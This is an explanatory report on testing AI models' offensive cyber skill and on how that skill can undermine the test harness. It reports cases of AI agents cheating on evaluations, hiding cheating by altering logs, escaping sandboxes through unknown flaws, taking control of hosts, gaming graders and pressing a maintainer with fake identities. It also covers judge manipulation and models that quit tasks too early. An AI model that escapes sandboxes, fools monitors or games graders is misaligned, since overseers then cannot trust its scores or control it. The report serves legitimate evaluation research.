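# Evaluating offensive cyber capability when the measured skill can subvert the test harness

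## How offensive cyber skill is tested

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. AI models gain this ability as they get better at programming. AI companies, specialist testing firms and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) now test new models for it, often before release. These tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do at its best. Measuring a model's propensity, or how often it takes a harmful action when it could, requires different tests.

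A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to gain control over a machine. Attackers write exploits to break into systems, while defenders write them to find out which flaws are severe and whether a repair works. A model that writes exploits well therefore helps defenders decide what to fix first but also lowers the expertise an attacker needs, as Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out in *ExploitGym*.

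### What depends on the result

OpenAI has tied several decisions to these tests. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, has a High level for cybersecurity and a Critical level above it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, a model can qualify as High by developing working remote exploits for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

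The rating affects a model's safeguards first, and it can also affect the release date. In July 2026, OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High and gave each one safeguards matched to its capabilities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In August, OpenAI delayed the release of a coming model, Astra, after concluding from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

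*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two access tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 and rated it Critical, it first gave access to a small group of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) explains that OpenAI limited access because the model could make attacks much more powerful if malicious users got hold of it.

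If a test understates a model's offensive cyber skill, a company may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. If it overstates the skill, defenders lose a tool they could have used. According to Axios, many defenders already complain that leading models refuse too much of their work.

### Test formats

The oldest format in common use is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task. Its designer hides a string of characters, the flag, where a solver can reach it only by breaking in. Submitting the flag proves the break-in, which makes marking easy. The tasks tend to be artificial, with planted flaws in fairly small programs. Models have also improved on them quickly. OpenAI reported 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. Tasks on which scores rise this fast will soon stop distinguishing between strong models.

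Exploit-writing benchmarks use real flaws in real software. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of between $10 and $30,485. It sets three kinds of task: detecting a new flaw, exploiting a given one, and patching it. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to the research group Epoch AI, it gives partial credit on a scale that starts with reaching the faulty code and ends with running any code the attacker chooses. Partial credit helps evaluators see when a model is nearing a threshold, since a pass-or-fail test would give zero both to a model that stops one step short of the top and to one that never gets started.

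A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which the model must carry out many connected steps, as an intruder in a company's network would. OpenAI reports that in one set of UK AISI runs, the agents had permission to attack the specified simulated networks and retrieve a flag, but not to touch anything else, although they also had open internet access. A task's scope is the set of systems and actions it permits. Ranges come closest to a real intrusion, but the published samples are small. OpenAI compared two of its models on a 32-step simulation called The Last Ones, which GPT-5.6 Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Ten attempts can show that a model is able to complete the simulation, but they are too few to estimate its success rate precisely.

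### One run, from prompt to score

ExploitGym, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Researchers at UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University designed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and access to their models, and helped with some of the runs. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes it as the next step after CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks on finding and analysing flaws that some of the same people had built.

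The benchmark has 898 tasks, each built on a real vulnerability that the software's developers had already patched. Ordinary programs account for 520 tasks, the Linux kernel for 193 and V8 for 185.

A run starts with a prompt that briefly describes the environment and the goal. The model also receives the program's source code and build instructions, the compiled program, a script that launches it, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers the flaw but does nothing useful for an attacker. By default, the researchers withhold the patch because it would reveal the root cause. The model works through an agent program, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which lets it read files, run commands and see the results. The model must turn the triggering input into an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges.

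Everything that runs and scores the test is the harness. In ExploitGym it has these parts:

- The sandbox is the restricted environment in which the model's commands run. Here it is a software container with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory.
- Network rules decide what the sandbox can reach. A proxy lets through downloads of standard software packages and of the tools needed to build V8, and blocks all other outside addresses.
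- The target machine runs the vulnerable program, in a container of its own or, for kernel tasks, in a virtual machine. The agent can send it inputs repeatedly and can ask a controller to reset it to a clean state.
- The stored answer is the flag. The harness generates it afresh and places it on the target, outside the agent's scope, where no legitimate interface will return it.
- Logs preserve the transcript, the record of what the model reasoned and did.
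- The grader decides whether the run counts as a success.

Wang and colleagues' grader first checks that the agent submitted the right flag, which is meant to show that it ran code without authorisation. A second AI agent then reads the first agent's transcript and the files it produced, and judges whether the exploit used the vulnerability that the task supplied. An agent that got in through an easier flaw nearby, or copied a publicly known exploit, fails the task even though it has the flag.

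The researchers checked two AI judges against 58 transcripts that two people had labeled by hand. The judge built on GPT-5.5 matched the human labels on all 58. The one built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 56, and in both errors it accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Normally both judges scored each captured flag and a human settled disagreements, but only the Claude judge scored the runs that Anthropic carried out, on Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. If it made errors there at the same rate, Mythos Preview's total would include about five exploits of the wrong flaw, which is too few to change the ranking.

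### What models have scored

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per task, with standard defences switched off. These defences include shuffling a program's layout in memory so that an attacker cannot predict it. They then repeated the solved tasks with defences switched on.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes (flag and intended flaw) | Still successful with defences on |
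|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17.5% of the benchmark) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13.4%). The models differed most on the kernel tasks, where GPT-5.5 solved 22, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one.

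The grading rule greatly affects the score. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags by an unintended route, and it would have scored 23.4% if every captured flag had counted. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that agents had usually come across a more powerful flaw while studying the one they were given. Occasionally, an agent decided that the supplied flaw was useless and looked for another. Wang and colleagues regard finding and using another flaw as a sign of capability in its own right. They still count only the intended flaw, both to compare models on the same problem and because a defender usually wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is.

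The researchers also warn that some of the tasks may be impossible. A flaw that crashes a program does not always give an attacker control over it, and the researchers do not have a working exploit for every task, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. If no model has solved the task, nobody can tell whether that judgement was right or the model gave up too soon. One advantage is that a model can hardly have memorised the answers, since most of the tasks have no existing solution.

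Scores have since risen a lot. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026, and that day reported an ExploitGym score of 48.5% for it, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. If OpenAI ran all 898 tasks, GPT-6 Cyber solved about 435. The pooled total for all models in the original experiments, including some longer runs, was 239.

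However, these figures are not all comparable. In June 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 25.95% for GPT-5.5 and 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The GPT-5.5 score is nearly twice the one in the original paper. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% is also higher than the 32.1% OpenAI later gave for its successor, even though OpenAI had said in August that the successor did better on ExploitGym. The August results came from a new internal version of the benchmark, run in more tightly secured environments. The most likely explanation is that changes to the harness changed the scores. If so, 48.5% can fairly be compared with 32.1% but not with 39.5% or 17.5%.

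### Why testers lower the safeguards and allow long runs

Companies that offer models to the public usually add misuse classifiers, which are programs that block requests that look like preparation for an attack. Wang and colleagues tried GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on. The filters stopped the agent before it had used a single tool in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it only explored its surroundings. The model would have scored zero on those runs, which would measure the effect of the filters but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The researchers therefore ran the main experiment through access programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic turn the filters off for approved security research.

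Training also teaches models to decline certain requests, so they can still refuse tasks when the filters are off. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks this way and GLM-5.1 refused 23. The effect can be far larger. On an internal set of advanced requests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the usual safeguards and only 2.0% with the looser Daybreak Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. An evaluator who wants to measure maximum capability needs a model that will attempt the tasks. For that reason, OpenAI had reduced the cyber refusals of the models it was testing on ExploitGym in July 2026, when those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

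Time and computing budgets raise a similar problem, because an attacker with a valuable target will not stop after two hours. At that limit, Mythos Preview was still working on 24% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, but Mythos Preview kept finding exploits well past two hours, with no clear levelling off. Its count of 157 is therefore lower than it would be with more time.

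The test budget can also change how models compare. On ExploitBench, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600. In its preview system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced the single score with a curve showing results at different levels of reasoning effort. That seems more honest, because any single score depends on how much the tester was willing to spend. Running GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per ExploitGym task, or about $31,000 for one pass through the benchmark.

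### Validity

A test is valid to the extent that its score reflects the skill it is meant to measure. Refusals, short time limits and impossible tasks can make the score understate a model's skill, because the model can fail for unrelated reasons.

Some test scores can mislead because of what the test counts. OpenAI has an internal test that rewards models both for finding serious flaws and for writing them up well. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. Treating that score as a measure of hacking skill would therefore give the wrong comparison. One hacking skill is also not a reliable proxy for the others. The testing firm Irregular recorded a sharp overall rise in capability from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, at 51% for the older model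 and 52% for the newer. ExploitGym is even narrower, testing only whether an agent can get from a known flaw to running code, mostly with defences off, and excluding Windows and phone software.

A test also loses validity when a model scores without using the skill. A flag is good evidence of an exploit only if there is no easier way to get it. To close off easier ways, Wang and colleagues removed built-in functions from the V8 test program that would have read the flag from a file, and they left out programs that already gave any user a command line. The judge serves the same purpose. The researchers say the proxy around the sandbox is there both to reduce security risks and to keep agents from finding answers by searching the web.

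## Why this skill can undermine its own test

The protections that make an ExploitGym score meaningful are mostly software, and ExploitGym measures how well models break software. A model that does well on the test may therefore be able to get around the protections too. The argument has four steps:

1. A score is evidence of skill only if the harness worked as intended during the run.
2. The harness consists of software and people.
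3. Evaluators run these tests to find models that can defeat software or, in tests of persuasion, people.
4. Evaluators should therefore trust a given harness less as the tested model's skill rises.

A flag doesn't show how the model got it. If the harness fails and nobody notices, the evaluator sees the same result as after a real exploit.

The test harness includes the people who check the runs. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff review transcripts by hand so that cheating does not inflate the published scores. To the best of the institute's knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. But that assurance depends on the reviewers and their monitoring software, and a skilled enough model might fool them too.

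A hacking test has to give the model tools, and a model that is good at hacking could use them to tamper with the marking. Tests of most other subjects do not have this problem. Knowing more chemistry helps a model do better on a chemistry quiz but gives it no power over the marking. The same model might also be a good hacker, but the organiser can guard against that by giving it no tools, so that it only reads a question and returns a letter.

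In the clearest real case, from July 2026, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal software-download service during ExploitGym runs, reached the internet, and looked for solutions to their tasks. Exploiting unknown flaws is also one of the skills behind OpenAI's High rating.

The fourth step depends on how two probabilities change as models get stronger. Let p be the chance that a model solves a task as intended, and q the chance that a model that doesn't solve it gets an undetected pass through a weakness in the harness. The share of passes that are genuine is p / (p + (1 − p)q). If p is 20% and q is 1%, about 96% of passes are genuine. If a stronger model raises p to 40% and q stays at 1%, the share rises to almost 99%. If q also rises, to 20%, the share falls to 77%. The share falls only if q grows by a larger factor than the odds of solving the task, p / (1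 − p). The argument is therefore strongest for very hard tasks, where p is close to zero and even a small q can account for most of the passes.

### Which skills threaten which parts

| Skill | What the test has to provide | Parts of the harness at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Flawed programs and the tools to attack them | Sandbox, network rules |
| Code execution | A place to run the model's own programs | Grader, stored answers, logs |
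| Persuasion | Someone, or another model, to address | Model graders, human participants, staff |

A model that can exploit software threatens the sandbox and the network rules because both depend on programs that can have flaws. The skill being tested can be the same one needed to escape the sandbox. A container normally shares the Linux kernel of its host machine, and many of ExploitGym's tasks involve exploiting the Linux kernel. OpenAI reports that on July 19 its agents adapted a published attack on a known kernel flaw and gained full control of the host machine. Once a model can reach the internet, its score may reflect what it looked up.

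A model that can run code can defeat a grader without escaping the sandbox if its programs can reach the answer or the grader itself. In one OpenAI training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to the environment that held the original and copied the answer. The grader gave it a positive reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI found the case only later, when it searched the models' written reasoning for cheating.

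OpenAI's models sometimes tried to hide cheating from the grader by erasing or altering their outputs and message logs. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

### How evaluators test persuasion

Sandboxes offer little protection against persuasion, because graders and staff have to read what the model writes. Developers now also test for persuasion. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which it uses to track dangerous capabilities.

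Studies with human participants usually score persuasion by how far opinions move. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a chatbot. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

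*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a similar score to compare AI with skilled people, in experiments with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, who had researched the topics in advance and could win cash prizes. The advantage seems to come from the amount of text the AI produced, because when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

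Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behavior by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. Donations are a better measure in one respect, since donating requires giving up money, while reporting an opinion only requires moving a slider. But at follow-up 5 to 10 months after the opinion studies, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

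*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) points out that rewarding a change of belief does not specify how the model should cause it. When only the outcome is scored, the model can do well by deceiving people, just as it can capture a flag by an unintended route.

Google DeepMind's researchers therefore measured how Gemini 3 Pro tried to influence people as well as whether it succeeded. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured changes in belief and actions such as signing a petition, and compared the results with those of people who read information cards instead. They also used a model to check the public policy conversations for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It found these tactics in 30.3%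 of responses when the researchers told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Gemini was not consistently more successful when it used the tactics more often.

Testing persuasion on people is slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a second model in place of the person to be persuaded. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. Depending on the test, success meant changing the second model's stated opinion, getting it to donate money, tricking it into saying a codeword, or earning a good mark from a model judge. The tests ranked the models very differently. The average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical order. The rankings differed partly because the scores mix ability with willingness. Claude Fable 5.1, for example,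 came first on two tests but refused to play the codeword game.

Two of these nine tests are circular because a model judge reads the persuasive text and marks its quality. Text that sways the judge gets a higher mark, so the score alone cannot show whether the writing was good or the judge was easily swayed. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated the marking with a judge from another company. The ranking barely changed on one test, but on the other the two judges' rankings correlated at only 0.73. Agreement between the judges is somewhat reassuring, although both could share the same weakness.

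Human participants are not a reliable check either. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had lied. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model persuaded people with false claims has to check the claims separately.

### Graders swayed by what they read

Within the harness, the evidence on persuasion is strongest for model graders. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive language to incorrect maths solutions without changing the maths. This raised marks by up to 8% on average. All 14 judges they tested were susceptible, and larger models were not much less so. Those judges are now old, but newer ones have similar problems.

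Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. At baseline, the judges rejected only 42.4% of wrong answers on average. When a wrong answer came with an ordinary, plausible explanation, the rejection rate fell by 12.7 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the kind of explanation. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect, so a model can mislead a judge without trying to.

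Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the explanations also made the judges accept more right answers. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss most of the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when an explanation came with them, although Luna was misled on a second dataset.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) is closer to how hacking tests are graded, because its judges read records of agents at work. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning in 800 records of agents using websites, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. With GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V as judges, the most effective kind of rewriting raised the share of failures marked as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points. Warning the judge not to trust the reasoning helped only partly, cutting the increase for GPT-4o from 27 points to 18.

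ExploitGym's judges also read the agent's transcript. Their close agreement with human labels is only weak evidence that a misleading transcript would not fool them. *Gaming the Judge* found that judges with similar accuracy on ordinary records differed considerably in how easily altered reasoning misled them. ExploitGym limits the damage by requiring a flag first, so a misled judge cannot pass a run that did not capture one.

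Models may learn to sway graders without anyone intending it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random error. For example, judges tend to favour answers that are long, use flattery or vouch for their own quality. If developers use the score as a training reward, the model can earn more by exploiting these biases than by improving its answers. OpenAI lists persuading model graders as a known form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

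There is much less evidence about staff. In UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, a sandboxed agent told to find out what it could about its situation identified the institute and inferred an employee's full name. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent in a July 2026 cyber range test used fake identities to press an outside software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

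So agents can learn who is testing them, and at least one has tried to deceive a real person to finish a task. Neither case involved persuading an evaluator to accept a false result. OpenAI found little evidence that its models had tried to fool human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. The persuasion studies are only a rough guide to whether an agent could mislead a reviewer, because they measure persuasion in live conversations with members of the public, while a reviewer usually reads a transcript and can check it against the logs.

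### Objections

Being good at the tasks may not make a model good at attacking the harness. ExploitGym gives the model a known flaw, but a model attacking the harness usually has to find its own. Skill at persuasion also seems to transfer poorly. The automated tests ranked models in different orders, and Cai and colleagues found that judges differed widely in which persuasive techniques worked on them. A high score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can defeat a particular grader.

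This objection is a good reason not to read too much into a single score, but it does not show that the harness is secure. The model can use any of its skills during the test, including those the test does not measure, and it may need only one weak part of the harness to subvert it. The July incident also shows that exploitation skill can transfer, since the models found and used unknown flaws in a service that was not one of their targets.

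Another objection is that a well-built harness may be much harder to break than any of the tasks. An example from UK AISI supports this. A configuration mistake had made one of its tasks impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

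But such a safety margin can shrink quickly. The ExploitGym score of OpenAI's specialised cyber models rose by about half in one generation. Evaluators also tend to replace tasks that become too easy with harder ones, which brings the tasks closer in difficulty to subverting the harness.

Long test runs also give models many chances to break the harness. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a break, the chance of at least one across ExploitGym's 898 tasks would be about 59%. A single break would hardly change the overall score. It becomes serious if agents in other runs can use it, and in OpenAI's case agents shared credentials and files across runs.

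A model that could defeat the harness may not try to. Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models did not try more often. AISI concludes that the rate depends heavily on how developers train a model. These findings are probably the best reason to doubt that q must rise with skill, since a model has to attempt a compromise before it can succeed. But AISI counted only the attempts it detected, and it warns that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect. If they already do, the monitor would undercount cheating by the strongest models and could miss a real upward trend.

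Finally, better models also help defenders. OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to search its research systems for weaknesses. It also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Evaluators have an advantage over the model they are testing because they can read the harness's code, change its rules and attack it themselves before the test begins.

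The best attacker available for testing the harness may be the new model itself. An older model may miss flaws that the new one will find, but if evaluators use the new one, they have to trust it to report everything it finds. Evaluators can remain as confident in the harness as before if they improve it faster than the models improve, but they cannot assume that a harness that withstood the last model will withstand the next.

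## Cheating, sandbox escape and harness compromise

Evaluators use the word "cheating" for anything from a web search to an attack on the servers that run the test. Looking up an answer spoils one result, but taking control of the grader could spoil all of them.

### Three definitions of cheating

AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the task's scope or breaks a stated rule to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. Failed attempts also count, because the definition is based on the model's conduct.

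The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, defines cheating by its effect on the measurement. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman write that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, and solves the task "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". The model need not break any stated rule. According to CAISI's *Background*, the agency considers only whether the solution went against the evaluator's intent, not whether the model understood, or should have understood, what the evaluator expected.

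In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, defines cheating on software tasks as improving performance "by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment" or by using strategies the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

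All three definitions fit a broad notion of cheating as reaching a task's goal by a route that the task was not meant to permit, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. Read literally, though, they give different verdicts on some cases:

| What the model does | AISI | CAISI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a walkthrough against the rules and finds nothing | Cheating | Not cheating | Not cheating |
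| Crashes the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, with no rule against it | Cheating only if out of scope | Cheating | Cheating only if the loophole is a bug in the environment |
| Downloads the target's source code although a badly written rule forbids it | Cheating | Not cheating | Cheating |

In practice the gap over failed searches is small, because CAISI and METR also track unsuccessful attempts. The source code case is more awkward, and it has actually occurred. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the agency had told models not to look up any additional information about a vulnerability, but thought it reasonable for them to download the vulnerable program's code, as human researchers often do. A model that did so broke the rule without harming the measurement, so marking it down would have made the score less accurate.

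CAISI's definition is the most useful of the three for judging a score, because a flag obtained through a shortcut is just as misleading when no rule forbade the shortcut. It is less useful for judging the model, which has access only to the task and its environment, not to the evaluator's intent.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts an act as cheating if the model could reasonably infer from its surroundings that the act was not allowed. The benchmark gives agents difficult assignments and plants opportunities to cheat. Phan, Yang and colleagues argue that a job candidate can know the work should be their own without the interviewer listing every forbidden act. On this view, coming across a clue that leads to the answer is not cheating, but following it to open the answer file is.

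The wording of a task can greatly affect how often agents cheat. An earlier chess test by another researcher asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues thought this left it unclear whether agents could get help from a chess engine. Cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence to ask agents to demonstrate chess ability against other players. Some of the agents that "cheated" under the original wording had probably just understood the task differently.

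None of these definitions requires proof of intent, which would be hard to get. Transcripts occasionally provide it, as in one CheatBench run where Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action. Most transcripts contain no such statement. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson et al., 2026) tested 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of CTF tasks from real competitions. Under the strictest instructions against cheating, models still cheated in 43 runs, but the paper records only seven instances in which a model mentioned the rule before breaking it.

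### Solution contamination and grader gaming

CAISI divides cheating into two categories. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring rule without doing what the task is meant to measure. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's old test logs for both and published these rates in late 2025:

| Benchmark | What models did | Category | Share of logs with a solution due to cheating |
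|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

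Old CTF tasks are especially prone to solution contamination because competitors publish write-ups of their solutions. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that, on another CTF benchmark, a version of an agent with web access solved 24.07% of the tasks, while the original solved 12.59%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag itself from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a write-up.

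Agents can find a benchmark's answers during a test without using the internet. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file that its staff had accidentally left within reach. Keeping a model offline helps prevent contamination during a test, but it does not address training data contamination, in which the model has seen the benchmark before the test begins.

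The clearest example of grader gaming comes from CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in software running on a server. To prove it has succeeded, the agent must cause a particular effect that the grader keeps checking for, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. On one task, GPT-4o had to write a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data. The server stopped responding, so the grader recorded a success. That result doesn't show whether GPT-4o could exploit the vulnerability, because a flood of traffic can also bring down a server that doesn't have it.

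CAISI had never told the models that they must use the specified vulnerability. It has since added that rule and a warning that crashing the server any other way counts as a failure.

The rates are lower bounds. People at CAISI confirmed every case they counted, but the AI tool that searched the logs may have missed others. The rates also exclude failed attempts, which were much more common. For instance, every model in the Cybench analysis tried at least once to guess a flag from the wording of the task, and none succeeded.

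The table does not establish that grader gaming is generally more common than contamination. The CVE-Bench analysis covered only 15 tasks, and several of them had loopholes that more than one model found, so a few faulty tasks can produce a high rate. The benchmarks also involved different sets of models.

In newer tests, Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 78 of 506 Cybench runs (about 15%) when they gave models no instruction against it. That is some fifty times CAISI's rate of 0.3% of all runs. The 78 runs made up 37.1% of the 210 passes.

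Newer models and easier web access probably explain part of the difference. CAISI found successful cheating on Cybench only by o3 and GPT-5, which were among the most capable models it examined. Those two models had to reach the web through general programming tools, while Kouremetis and colleagues gave every agent a search tool.

The two teams also counted cheating differently. CAISI counted solutions that were due to cheating, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass with signs of cheating, such as a search for the particular challenge, even if the search didn't provide the answer. A pass that involved cheating is poor evidence of whether a model has the skill. With no instruction about cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks, 11 of them with signs of cheating. With a simple instruction not to cheat, it passed 20, none with signs of cheating. Since it failed only three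 tasks under that instruction, it must have solved at least eight of those 11 without signs of cheating.

### Sandbox escape and harness compromise

A model compromises the harness when its own actions give it unintended access to, or control over, any part of the harness. This differs from cheating, which concerns the route the model takes to its goal. A model that breaks into the target machine and reads the flag has done the task, but one that gets the same flag from the evaluator's files has compromised the harness.

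In a sandbox escape, the model gets past the barrier around its sandbox and can then act on systems that should have been out of reach. Every escape is also a harness compromise, since the sandbox is part of the harness. But a model can compromise the harness without leaving the sandbox, for example by tampering with a grader or finding a stored answer.

An isolation error is a path out of the test that the operators left open. For example, if they forget to block internet access, a model can reach outside systems with an ordinary web request, which reveals very little about its hacking skill. An escape through a working barrier does reveal skill, and the operators cannot prevent the next one just by correcting a setting.

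Cheating and compromise often occur together, but either can happen alone. GPT-4o cheated when it crashed the CVE-Bench server, but it never gained access to anything it shouldn't have had. Conversely, a model might take control of the logs and then solve the task as intended, in which case the score would be correct but the evaluator could no longer confirm it.

### Hard cases

| Case | Cheating? | Harness compromise? | Sandbox escape? |
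|---|---|---|---|
| The target fails to start, and the model gets the flag through a misconfigured management service | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| The model finds the answer on the open web, using access it was given | Yes, if the task is meant to test its own skill | No | No |
| The model attacks a real site that it mistakes for the target | No | No | No, but there is an isolation error |
| The model breaks into the target by a simpler method than the designer expected | Usually not | No | No |

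OpenAI (2024) describes the management service case in the system card for its o1 models. An early version of o1-preview, without the final safety training, was attempting a CTF task that required it to exploit software in a separate container, but the container had failed to start because of a bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure. While looking for the container on the network, the model found a service for managing containers, which a misconfiguration had left accessible. The model briefly tried to repair the broken container. When that failed, it used the service to start a new copy in a way that revealed the flag.

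OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was benign and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting it expected from its models. But it also saw elements of power seeking and instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources. When the model could not reach its goal, it acquired more access and used that to reach the goal another way.

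This would count as cheating under all three definitions, because the model went beyond the target, avoided the skill being tested and exploited a bug in the environment. OpenAI's word "benign" is compatible with that, since it describes the harm done and not the flag's value as evidence. CAISI's categories are harder to apply because a flag is both the answer to a CTF task and the proof of success. Stealing one is therefore both solution contamination and a way to satisfy the grader without doing the intended work.

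Whether this was a sandbox escape depends on the barrier in question. The model gained control over containers other than its own, but OpenAI says that it did not rely on the containers or the virtual machine for security and that its infrastructure remained secure.

The o1-preview case is now mainly of historical interest. The model solved only 2.5% of the professional-level CTF tasks, even with 12 attempts per task, and OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk as Low. It got its flag because the operators had made a mistake, whereas the models that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026 exploited a previously unknown flaw.

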